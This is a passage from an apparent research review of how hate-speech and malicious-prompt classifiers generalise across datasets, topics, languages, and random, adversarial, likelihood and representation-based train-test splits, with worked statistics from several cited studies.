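Yin and Zubiaga compare the guidelines of four datasets. Waseem and Hovy treated a sexist or racial slur as grounds for a hateful label, while Davidson and colleagues told annotators that an offensive word was not enough by itself. HatEval covers only hate against women or immigrants, so a tweet attacking disabled people would be labelled "not hateful" there but hateful in the Founta data. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that such differences create "essentially different tasks".

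Let a(x) be the label of post x under the rules of the training dataset A, and b(x) its label under those of the test dataset B. For posts drawn from B, the error of a classifier f satisfies

Pr( f(x) ≠ b(x) ) ≤ Pr( f(x) ≠ a(x) ) + Pr( a(x) ≠ b(x) )

The first term on the right is the classifier's error in applying A's rules to B's posts. The second is the disagreement between A's and B's rules, which would remain even if the classifier were perfect. Suppose that B has 1,000 posts, of which 300 are hateful under A's rules and only 200, all among those 300, are hateful under B's. A classifier that followed A's rules perfectly would have a recall of 100% on B but a precision of 67%, for an F1 of 80%. Researchers could measure the second term by relabelling a sample of B under A's rules, but an ordinary cross-dataset test does not include this step.

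The type of error hints at its cause. When the training rules are broader than the test rules, as in this example, the classifier raises false alarms, which lowers precision. HatEval's list of targets is narrower than Waseem and Hovy's, so the difference in definitions should mainly have lowered precision in Arango and colleagues' test. Instead, recall fell to about 13%. Most attacks on women or immigrants would probably count as sexist or racist under Waseem and Hovy's rules too, so differing definitions are unlikely to explain most of the drop in recall.

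Researchers have tried to reduce the problem by merging labels, but this only partly works. Wiegand and colleagues merged labels into two classes, "abuse" and "no abuse", and thought this removed the differences that would prevent a fair comparison. But a rude tweet that is neither sexist nor racist is "no abuse" in the Waseem and Hovy data and may be abuse in the Founta data. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) warns that merging hate, offence and abuse may inflate apparent recall on some datasets. Yin and Zubiaga note that broad labels such as "toxic" or "abusive" transfer best, probably because people agree more easily on what is offensive than on what is hateful.

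Researchers can also test a classifier only on datasets that share its definition of hate. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark of text written by language models, left out two detectors because their definitions differed from the benchmark's, and a third because its developers had not disclosed a definition.

### Five topics under one labelling scheme

A cleaner test changes the topic of the posts but keeps the labelling rules the same. For *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022) collected 100,000 English and 100,000 Turkish tweets from 2020 and 2021, each set split evenly across five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. They removed near-duplicates and limited how many tweets any user could contribute. Five annotators from a pool of 20 labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or normal under the same guidelines.

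They trained BERT models on one topic and tested them on another. If M(S, T) is the score of a model trained on topic S and tested on topic T, then

recovery(S, T) = M(S, T) / M(T, T)

decay(S, T) = ( M(S, T) − M(S, S) ) / M(S, S)

Recovery is the difference in performance between two models on the same topic, like the difference between two entries in a column of Wiegand and colleagues' table. Decay is the change in one model's performance when it is tested on a different topic, like the difference between two entries in a row.

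Recovery averaged 96% in English and 92% in Turkish. Gender was among the hardest topics to recover from others, at 91% in both languages. Toraman and colleagues conclude that models trained on sports generalise worst, because their scores decayed by 11% in English and 15% in Turkish. But part of that decay occurs because sports tweets are the easiest to classify, so a model trained on them starts from a higher score. In English, the sports model's recovery averaged 94%, compared with 95% for politics.

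For comparison, recovery averages about 79% over the 30 pairs in Wiegand and colleagues' table, so changing the topic alone seems to reduce performance much less than changing the whole dataset. But we can't attribute the whole difference to labelling rules, because Toraman and colleagues also held the platform, period, annotators and collection method constant.

The two studies also use different metrics. Toraman and colleagues report weighted F1, which weights each class by its size. Only 7% of their English tweets are hateful, so if F1 on that class dropped from 50% to zero, the overall score would fall by less than 4 points. The average loss in English was about 3 points, so these figures cannot rule out a collapse in detecting hate. The Turkish result is stronger evidence against such a collapse. In Turkish, 28% of tweets are hateful, and a drop from 70% to zero on that class would lower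 the overall score by 19 points, but the average loss was only about 6.

In the same data, mismatched labels can also lower a model's score. Toraman and colleagues tested HateBERT, an existing model that separates hate from everything else, after merging their own hateful and offensive tweets into one class. Offensive tweets make up 79% of that class, and even a perfect detector of hate alone would miss all of them and have a weighted F1 of only 0.66. A BERT model trained on the merged labels scored 0.86. HateBERT scored 0.49, so the label mismatch cannot fully explain its low score. The researchers suggest that its training on Reddit posts was a cause.

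### Transfer between languages

Testing in a different language usually means testing on a different dataset too. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate version of the language model LLaMA-3-8B on hate speech data in each of 14 languages, then tested each version on all 14. They limited most training sets to about 9,000 posts, half of them hateful, so that English would not benefit from far more data.

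Models trained and tested on the same language had macro F1 scores between 75% and 96%. Transfer varied much more:

| Training language | Test language | Macro F1 | Macro F1 when trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85% | 85% |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79% | 80% |
| English | French | 78% | 94% |
| English | German | 69% | 90% |
| Bengali | French | 51% | 94% |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38% | 91% |

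Always giving the same answer would score about 33% on the Arabic test set, so the Chinese model had learned almost nothing useful for Arabic. Models trained on one language could recognize explicit insults and threats even in a distant language, but they often missed sarcasm and historical allusions.

Bokaei and colleagues looked for properties of the language pairs that predicted transfer. Similarity between the languages correlated most strongly with F1 (0.46), followed by overlap in the years of collection (0.35). Difference in the amount of hateful training data correlated weakly and negatively (−0.19). These factors leave much unexplained, including why Indonesian training data worked well on Persian. The researchers suggest that shared cultural references may help, a hypothesis they base on reading examples.

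Labelling rules may also have an influence, because most of the languages have separate datasets with their own guidelines. One team compiled the English, French, German and Spanish data, which transfer relatively well to one another. Yin and Zubiaga describe an experiment in which Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020) avoided this confound by having people translate the same test posts into several languages. With the posts and labels fixed, the loss from English to German was less than a third of the loss from English to Turkish. Yin and Zubiaga note that losses across languages tend to be smaller in studies with such controls.

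Compared with training on the test language alone, training on all 14 languages together raised scores by 5 points for Spanish and 4 for German, but lowered them by 16 for Persian and Malay and 13 for Bengali. The combined data included posts in Persian, Malay and Bengali, so a lack of relevant examples cannot explain the losses. Scores for these three languages still fell by 10 to 15 points when the researchers drew the same number of posts from every language. Training only on groups of languages that had transferred well to one another raised scores by up to 6 points and lowered none. However, the researchers chose the groups using results on the same test sets, so the gains may be smaller on new data.

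### Leaving one dataset out

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how large the gap can be when the training data is already varied. Fomin studied classifiers for a related task, detecting malicious prompts, which are inputs meant to make a language model do something harmful or unauthorised. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related ones for testing. The main classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt.

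Fomin measured performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time. The share of pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher therefore rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the gap in AUC between the two tests ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

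Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from the activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In those eleven, which hold 61% of all the prompts, recognising the source is enough to know the label.

Based on the dataset sizes and class shares that Fomin reports, a rule that used this shortcut alone, scoring each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset, would have an AUC of about 0.97 under a random split. That is higher than the real classifier's 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets, even though the score does not depend on what the prompt asks for. The rule would be useless on a new dataset.

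Single-class datasets do not account for the whole gap. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out scores still differed by an average of 12.5 points, weighted by size. Single-class datasets also complicate the measurement. AUC requires both classes, so Fomin had to pool the predictions of 17 different classifiers across all the held-out datasets. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks the prompts in its own test set well.

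Accuracy on individual held-out datasets ranged from 43% to nearly 100%, with an average of 81%. The range is more useful than the average to a developer facing a new source of prompts. Fomin warns that testing on held-out datasets understates the performance gap in real use when the datasets were built in similar ways. This applies to hate speech datasets, nearly all of which contain far more hate than a live feed. Yin and Zubiaga also caution against treating cross-dataset scores as the final measure of generalisation.

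### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven methods of improving performance on the held-out datasets. They changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Three weighted datasets or categories of prompt differently, and another balanced the classes. A fifth, adversarial training, penalised the classifier for keeping information that identified the source dataset, and gained 0.4 points. Deleting 22 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts worked best.

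The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that distinguished the datasets must also have carried information about whether prompts were malicious. This overlap is likely when many datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, because anything that separates a malicious dataset from a harmless one also separates the two labels.

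Researchers have applied similar methods to hate speech. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists pooling datasets and adversarial training against platform-specific signals among the common approaches. Neither specifies which definition of hate a model should apply. Yin and Zubiaga describe an alternative by Waseem, Thorne and Bingel (2018), who trained one network on two datasets but gave each dataset its own final layer. The shared layers could learn features useful for both datasets, while each final layer learned the labelling rules of its own. This worked clearly better than merging the datasets, and it matched models trained on each dataset separately. To use such a network on a new platform, a developer would still have to choose the final layer closest to the platform's rules or label enough posts to train another.

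## Splits that make training and test data differ on purpose

Testing a classifier on another dataset usually changes the labelling rules along with the posts, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this by re-dividing a single dataset so that the test part differs from the training part in a chosen way. A chronological split trains on older posts and tests on newer ones. Other splits separate short texts from long ones, or common wording from rare wording. Scores on these splits are usually lower than on a random split, but they do not necessarily predict future performance better.

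### The dispute over random splits

Many language tasks have a standard split, a fixed division of a dataset into training and test data that all researchers use. A new system counts as an improvement if it scores higher on that test set. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) checked whether such rankings are stable. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers (programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on) that had each set a record on the same collection of Wall Street Journal articles. They could still run six of the nine, and on the standard split these six ranked in the same order as published, with every difference statistically significant.

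Gorman and Bedrick then re-divided the sentences at random 20 times, retrained the taggers and compared each with the next in the ranking using McNemar's test. This test uses only the words that one tagger gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two are equally good, each should be right on about half of these words. Four of the five neighbouring pairs differed significantly, in the expected order, in at least 19 of the 20 splits. In the fifth pair, the Stanford tagger had beaten another tagger, LAPOS, by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, but it was significantly better in only one random split. Gorman and Bedrick recommended that anyone claiming a new best system also evaluate it on repeated random splits.

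Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits are also too optimistic, because users want a system to work on new text, not just on more sentences from the same articles. Gorman and Bedrick's results hint at this. Their taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one, probably because sentences from the same article ended up in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article and only once in the test set. A random split would usually spread the occurrences of such a word across both sets.

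The two papers address different questions. Repeated random splits show whether one system reliably beats another on text from P, the distribution behind the dataset, but not whether it also does so on Q, the distribution of future text. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from their own tagger, its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but its score on articles from another news agency rose from 0.927 to 0.930. In a 2026 review, Dhar and colleagues, including Søgaard, conclude that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

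### Length splits and adversarial splits

For a length split, Søgaard and colleagues tested on about the longest 10% of sentences and trained on the rest, so every test sentence was longer than any training sentence.

An adversarial split makes the two parts as different as possible, which requires a measure of difference. Søgaard and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far:

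W(P, Q) = the minimum over γ of E[ d(x, x′) ], with (x, x′) drawn from γ

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two texts, and γ is any way of matching the texts of P with those of Q. For two sets of equal size, this means finding the one-to-one pairing with the smallest average distance. Suppose three training posts contain 0, 1 and 5 swear words and three test posts contain 1, 3 and 5. Pairing them in that order gives differences of 1, 2 and 0, which average 1, and no other pairing has a smaller average.

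Checking every possible split is out of the question. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 test posts from just 100. Søgaard and colleagues therefore used an approximation:

1. Measure the Wasserstein distances between individual texts and store the texts in a ball tree, which groups nearby items into nested "balls" so that a search can skip distant groups.
2. Pick one text at random as the centre of the test set.
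3. Put its k nearest neighbours in the test set and use the remaining texts for training and validation.
4. Repeat with other centres and average the scores over five runs.

Each test set is thus a cluster of similar texts that differs from much of the training data. It is not necessarily the most different test set possible, and the split does not depend on which texts the model gets wrong.

The features used to measure distance also matter. In the blog post *Your train-test split may be doing you a disservice*, ljvmiranda921 (2022) tried the method on three datasets for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.81 on one dataset and from 0.46 to 0.31 on another, but only from 0.86 to 0.85 on the third. Some hand-picked test texts from the third were full of sports scores, dates and sums of money, possibly because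 the method compared texts by word counts. A length split made one dataset easier, raising F1 from 0.46 to 0.49.

Speech recognition provides a clearer example of an adversarial split that isn't harder. *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux, 2022) split recordings in five languages by maximising the Wasserstein distance between the words in the training and test transcripts. Error rates were mostly similar to those on random splits. The length and loudness of a recording predicted errors more consistently than the other features examined, and the adversarial split did not target either. Making training and test data differ makes a test harder only if they differ in something that affects the model.

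### Likelihood splits

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, put rare wording in the test set. They used GPT-2, an early language model that assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the score is the log-likelihood

s(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

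The texts with the lowest scores go into the test set. In the main version, the researchers first trained GPT-2 on the dataset. To avoid scoring texts the model had been trained on, they divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a copy of GPT-2 trained on the other two.

Every extra token lowers the score, so long texts tend to end up in the test set. To control for this, Godbole and Jia made a second version that groups texts by length and tests on the lowest-scoring share of each group. A third version reverses the split, training on unlikely texts and testing on likely ones. The table gives accuracy on three tasks: turning questions into database queries (Spider), judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (SNLI), and answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

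| Dataset and model | Random | Likelihood | Likelihood, length controlled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 83.9% |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5% | 82.6% | 82.1% | 85.8% |

Length explains part of the drop on Spider but none of it on the other two. The reversed splits were no harder than random ones, so a difference between training and test texts lowers the score only when the test texts are the unusual ones. The Wasserstein distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this asymmetry.

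Some unusual texts are also hard for people to classify. On SNLI, estimated human accuracy fell from 88.7% on random splits to 83.6% on the likelihood split, so part of the model's 8-point drop probably comes from ambiguous or mislabelled examples. On hate speech data, a likelihood split would probably select misspelled slurs and newly coined terms, but also garbled posts that annotators could not label reliably.

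Godbole and Jia offer their splits as a complement to other tests. They did not check whether scores on these splits match performance on newly collected text, which a developer needs to know to make a forecast.

### Seven tasks with new test data

Søgaard and colleagues did make that comparison. For each of seven tasks, they obtained a new sample from a similar source, on which a user would expect the system to work. For headline generation, emoji prediction and news classification, the new sample was more recent text from the same collection. They trained the tagger on text from the Wall Street Journal and tested it on text from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. For two probing tasks, which test what information a model's representation of a sentence contains, the new sample came from a different collection of books. For quality estimation, which predicts how much editing a machine translation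 needs, they used a second, unofficial test set.

Because the difficulty of guessing varies between samples, they report most results as error reductions over a baseline:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

where p_s is the system's performance and p_b the baseline's. If guessing is right 50% of the time and the system 90%, r is 0.8, because the system removes four-fifths of the errors. The baseline guesses at random, except in headline generation, where it copies the input sentence.

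| Task | Random | Length | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probing: which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing: whether two adjacent words were swapped | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Quality estimation (an error, so lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
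| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, length splits on five, and adversarial splits on four. On emoji prediction and news classification, the length split gave higher scores than the random one, perhaps because longer texts contain more clues.

Interpreting these results requires knowing how similar the new samples are to the old data. For the tagger, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell texts apart by their common words. It distinguished two parts of the original dataset with 64% accuracy, and the original from the new sample with 69%, so the vocabulary had not changed much. They acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result, but say the other tasks do not have this problem.

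### How much closer the adversarial splits came

Søgaard and colleagues summarise the table by the mean squared difference from the new samples. It is 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits, which makes adversarial splits look nearly three times as accurate. (They also give 0.179 for standard splits, but the scores in their table yield about 0.05.)

Squaring gives large gaps much more weight, and the two probing tasks, which have the largest gaps, account for 88% of the random splits' total squared error. Over the other five tasks, the mean squared error is about 0.005 for random splits, 0.004 for adversarial splits and 0.009 for length splits. Most of the adversarial splits' error on these five tasks comes from emoji prediction, where the score was below random guessing on the adversarial split but above it on new tweets.

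Counting the tasks on which each type of split came closer to the new score is less sensitive to a few large gaps. Adversarial splits came closer on five of the seven tasks, while random splits came closer on emoji prediction and, very slightly, on headline generation. This supports the recommendation to use adversarial splits when no new data is available, but seven tasks are few, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on which ones are included. Adversarial scores were also too high on some tasks and too low on others, so a developer who has only an adversarial score cannot tell which way it is wrong.

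### What the results imply about covariate shift

Under covariate shift, where only the texts change, one can calculate the error of a classifier f on Q by reweighting examples from P, provided that every text that can occur in Q can also occur in P:

R_Q(f) = E_P[ w(x) · 1( f(x) ≠ y ) ], where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

The indicator 1(…) is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. Texts that are twice as common in Q as in P count double. Søgaard and colleagues treat a biased split as simulating such a shift. Even their "worst-case" splits often underestimated the error on new samples, so they conclude that the covariate shift assumption is invalid.

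This does not follow. An adversarial split approximately maximises the distance between training and test data, not the error. If a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test posts wrong, putting all the weight on those 50 gives an error of 100%, so some weighting can match any higher error on new data. Refuting the assumption would require showing that the correct weights, Q(x)/P(x), do not reproduce the error on new data. Even then, the mismatch could come from texts that never occur in P, such as posts about COVID-19 when the dataset is from 2017, because no weight exists for them.

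For the probing tasks, however, covariate shift is the most natural explanation of the gap. Whether a sentence contains a given word does not depend on which book it comes from, and a swapped pair of words is nearly always recognisable from the text alone. The labelling rule therefore hardly changed between the two collections of books, yet these tasks had two of the three largest gaps between random splits and new samples, including the largest.

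Godbole and Jia's Spider data shows how reweighting can fail even when the labels stay consistent. In one version of their likelihood split, T5-base scored 64.8% on the development set, compared with 80.6% after a random split. The likelihood split contained more difficult queries, with 25% in the hardest of four categories instead of 16%. Reweighting the random-split accuracies to the new mix of categories gives

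0.077 × 92.3% + 0.435 × 82.3% + 0.233 × 78.4% + 0.254 × 62.9% ≈ 77%

The change in difficulty therefore accounts for only about 3.5 of the 16 points. All the questions came from one dataset, and GPT-2 scored only their wording, so a change in the labelling rules cannot explain the rest. Four categories are too coarse to describe how the questions changed. The model had also trained on different questions, but the reweighting formula applies only if the classifier stays the same.

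Søgaard and colleagues' results do support the narrower conclusion that a model can score even lower on new data than on a deliberately biased split.

### Word segmentation in 19 languages

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, appear to contradict Søgaard and colleagues. They studied morphological segmentation, which divides words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s". For each of 19 languages, they set aside 10% to 50% of the words as a "new" sample. They split the rest 9 to 1 into training and evaluation parts, either at random or adversarially, then compared each model's scores on the evaluation part and the new sample. They repeated this many times with four models. The table shows average F1 for the most accurate one, a conditional random field.

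| How the new sample was drawn | How the remaining words were split | Evaluation part | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random | Adversarially | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarially | At random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarially | Adversarially | 0.67 | 0.59 |

In the first two rows, the new sample is a random part of the same dataset, so a random split should predict its score on average. Random splits do predict it almost perfectly, while adversarial splits give estimates that are too pessimistic. Liu and Dorr say they would have preferred words from other domains but could not find suitable datasets.

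When the new sample was drawn adversarially, adversarial splits predicted performance on it better than random splits did. Across all four models, the average gap between the evaluation score and the new score was 0.09 for adversarial splits and 0.15 for random ones, and both kinds of split overestimated the new score. This agrees with Søgaard and colleagues. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as new data. A random split is the better guide if future inputs resemble the dataset, and an adversarial split may be better if they do not.

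Liu and Dorr also favour random splits because models trained on them scored higher on the new samples (0.65 compared with 0.59 in the last two rows). This is an argument about training rather than evaluation. An adversarial split withholds a whole region of the data from the model, but a developer can retrain on all the data after the test.

Liu and Dorr's results on rankings bear more directly on Gorman and Bedrick's question. The four models ranked in the same order on the evaluation part and on a randomly drawn new sample in 91.5% of cases with random splits and 90.3% with adversarial splits. With adversarially drawn new samples, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. Random splits did slightly better both times, though Liu and Dorr counted the two most common orders as one because two of the models scored so similarly.

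### Keeping related examples apart

More recent methods separate examples by a specific feature that a model might memorise. *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation* (Babl, Hennen and colleagues, 2025) examined names that occur in both the training and test parts of named-entity datasets. It compared ordinary F1 with a version that counts recall only on names absent from training. Across five datasets and three models, the difference ranged from about 2 to 15 points. On the dataset with the largest differences, two models both scored 94% on ordinary F1 but 79% and 82% on the stricter version.

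To remove the overlap, Babl and colleagues treat each document as a point in a network and link two documents by the number of names they share. An algorithm divides the network into training, development and test parts of the required sizes while cutting as few links as possible. On four of seven datasets, this left no names shared between the parts. They did not test whether scores on these splits predict performance on new documents. Such scores may be too low, because future documents will mention familiar names as well as new ones.

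Related examples can also exaggerate one model's lead over another. *Refnd*, a 2026 study of data leakage, tested models that predict the antimicrobial strength of peptides (short chains of amino acids). On random splits, the correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.66 for a neural network and 0.60 for a linear model. Keeping each family of similar peptides on the same side of the split lowered both to roughly 0.51, which removed most of the network's lead.

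A similar split for hate speech could link posts that share an author, a search term or near-identical wording. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) instead divides hate speech data by a model's internal representations, which avoids choosing such features in advance. Some datasets have flaws that no split can fix. In the Waseem and Hovy data, a single account wrote nearly all the racist tweets, so keeping each author's tweets together leaves either the training set or the test set with almost no racist tweets.

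## Splits built from a model's internal representations

In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) grouped posts by how a trained classifier represents them internally and held out whole groups for testing. On one dataset, F1 for hateful posts was about 82% with random splits but mostly between 0% and 25% with the harder of their two splitting methods.

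### From posts to clusters

A language model such as BERT processes a post in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every word. BERT also places an extra token at the start of the post, and the classifier picks a label using the numbers the last layer computes for this token. These numbers are the post's hidden representation. The standard version of BERT has 768 of them, and they work like coordinates, so posts that the model processes in a similar way lie close together.

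Before a model has trained on hate speech, these coordinates reflect general features of language. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled posts and changes the coordinates so that posts with different labels move apart. The method of Züfle and colleagues uses the coordinates after fine-tuning:

1. Set aside a random 10% of the posts as independent data.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the other 90%, using the independent data to choose settings and decide when to stop.
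3. Record the model's hidden representation of each post in the 90%, and optionally reduce it to fewer numbers.
4. Group these posts into clusters by their representations.
5. Assign whole clusters to a training part and a test part. The test part must contain 10% of the posts and have the same class shares as the training part.
6. Fine-tune new copies of the language model on the training part and score them on the test part.

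Because the class shares are equal, a label shift cannot explain a lower score.

When points have hundreds of coordinates, the distances between them become less informative, and a few coordinates can dominate those distances. In step 3, the researchers therefore also tried two techniques for reducing the number of coordinates to 10, 50 and 200. UMAP, a general-purpose algorithm, links each point to its near neighbours and then finds a layout in fewer dimensions that roughly preserves those links. A bottleneck is an extra layer just before the classification step. During fine-tuning, it makes the model compress each post into, for example, 50 numbers, which keep mainly the information needed to predict the label.

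Step 4 used k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each post to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its posts. It repeats the assigning and moving until the clusters stop changing.

### Two rules for choosing the test clusters

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts, 250 of them hateful, and k-means divides the posts into six clusters. The test set needs 25 hateful posts and 75 others.

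| Cluster | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 400 |
| C | 10 | 250 |
| D | 5 | 45 |
| E | 20 | 30 |
| F | 5 | 5 |

Subset-Sum-Split looks for a set of clusters whose class counts add up to the target. Here D and E together have 25 hateful posts and 75 others, so they become the test set, even if they are far apart. If no combination matches the target exactly, the method takes the one with the closest counts and adds posts from another cluster to reach the target.

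Closest-Split is designed to put the test part as far as possible from the training part. It starts the test part with the cluster farthest from the rest, if that cluster is small enough, and keeps adding the nearest remaining cluster until the next one would exceed the target. For example, say F is the farthest cluster, E is nearest to F, and D comes next. F and E together have 25 hateful posts and 35 others. Adding D would bring the number of hateful posts to 30, so the rule stops adding clusters and adds the 40 non-hateful posts nearest to the test clusters. The test part then occupies a single region, and the training part contains few posts from that region.

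Both rules try every number of clusters from 3 to 50. Subset-Sum-Split keeps the solution closest to the target, with as few clusters as possible. Closest-Split keeps the one that needs the fewest individually added posts.

### Results on Reddit and HateXplain

Züfle and colleagues developed the method on 22,317 Reddit comments that Qian and colleagues had published in 2019. Qian and colleagues had used hate keywords to find conversations in ten forums, and 23.5% of the comments are hateful. Züfle and colleagues combined both rules with seven kinds of representation, four language models and three random starts for k-means to make 168 splits. They trained a model three times on each split.

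They then tested the most successful settings on a second dataset, HateXplain. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (*HateXplain*, 2020) used lists of hate terms to select 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and each post received the majority label. All three disagreed on 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues excluded from their analysis. Of the rest, 31% are hateful, 28% offensive and 41% normal.

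On the Reddit data, Subset-Sum-Split usually lowered accuracy from about 91% to between 75% and 85%, but results varied widely, and accuracy rose to 95% on one split. Closest-Split lowered scores for every model and every kind of representation. F1 on hateful posts was mostly between 0% and 25%, while flipping a coin for each post would score about 32%. Accuracy was mostly between 65% and 75%, below the 76.5% that a program would get by never flagging anything.

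On HateXplain, macro F1 fell by about 15 points with Subset-Sum-Split and about 36 with Closest-Split. Züfle's master's thesis, which shares the paper's title, gives exact figures for the hardest setting, Closest-Split with a 50-number bottleneck. The last column shows how models trained on the Closest-Split training set performed on the independent data from step 1.

| Model | Random split | Closest-Split | Independent data |
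|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.0% | 27.1% | 64.8% |
| BERT-medium | 60.2% | 21.6% | 60.8% |
| HateBERT | 66.3% | 21.7% | – |
| RoBERTa | 64.1% | 29.5% | 65.4% |

BERT-medium is a smaller version of BERT, and HateBERT is a version trained further on abusive Reddit posts. The thesis lists the same independent scores for HateBERT as for BERT-base, including the standard errors. This is probably a copying mistake, so the table leaves that entry out.

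Guessing at random among the three classes would give a macro F1 of about 33%, so all four models did worse than chance on Closest-Split. Their AUC was also close to chance, at 46% to 51% compared with 80% to 84% on random splits, so changing the thresholds would not have helped much.

### Three checks

Models trained on the Closest-Split training data did about as well on an independent random sample of the dataset as models trained on a random split. Low scores on the Closest-Split test set therefore can't be explained by the split removing something from the training data that the models needed to learn the task.

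A split might also be hard only for the model that produced it. Züfle and colleagues therefore trained and tested every model on every other model's Closest-Split. The table gives macro F1 on HateXplain.

| Model that produced the split | BERT-base | BERT-medium | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27.1% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| BERT-medium | 36.6% | 21.6% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
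| HateBERT | 27.7% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| RoBERTa | 31.1% | 29.7% | 32.4% | 29.5% |

The models averaged 25% on their own splits and 32% on each other's, which is still about the level of guessing. Züfle and colleagues conclude that researchers could produce a split with one model and use it to compare several. But the model that produced a split always scores lowest on it, though only narrowly in RoBERTa's case. HateBERT scores highest on random splits but lowest on its own. A fair comparison would therefore need a split from a model that isn't being compared.

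Different models produced test parts that shared between 25% and 49% of their posts, whereas two random tenths of a dataset would share about 10%. RoBERTa's own test parts shared only 18% of their posts when k-means started from different centres, yet all of them were hard. HateXplain therefore has more than one set of posts that produces such low scores. This is less surprising given that the models misclassify about a third of the dataset even after a random split.

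The last check, on the Reddit data, used representations from the same language models before fine-tuning, and most of the difficulty disappeared. In half of the 16 settings for Closest-Split, F1 on hateful posts was higher than on a random split, and the lowest score was 62.6%. Holding out a group of posts with similar general language features lowers performance only slightly. The large drops occur only when the representations come from a model fine-tuned on the labels.

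### Word overlap, keywords and websites

Züfle and colleagues looked for visible properties of the splits that could explain the drop in F1. On HateXplain, the drop was smaller when the test posts shared more words with the training posts (correlation −0.51). It was larger when the test part contained more rare words (0.44) and when more of the keywords used to collect the dataset were under-represented in training (0.32). A keyword counted as under-represented if fewer than half of its occurrences were in the training part, even though that part is nine times the size of the test part. On the Reddit data, only the number of under-represented keywords correlated significantly with the drop (0.47).

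Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The correlations also include three random splits, whose drop is zero by definition, so part of each correlation may reflect how Closest-Splits differ from random splits rather than what makes some Closest-Splits harder than others. The researchers conclude that no surface property could replace the hidden representations as a basis for the split.

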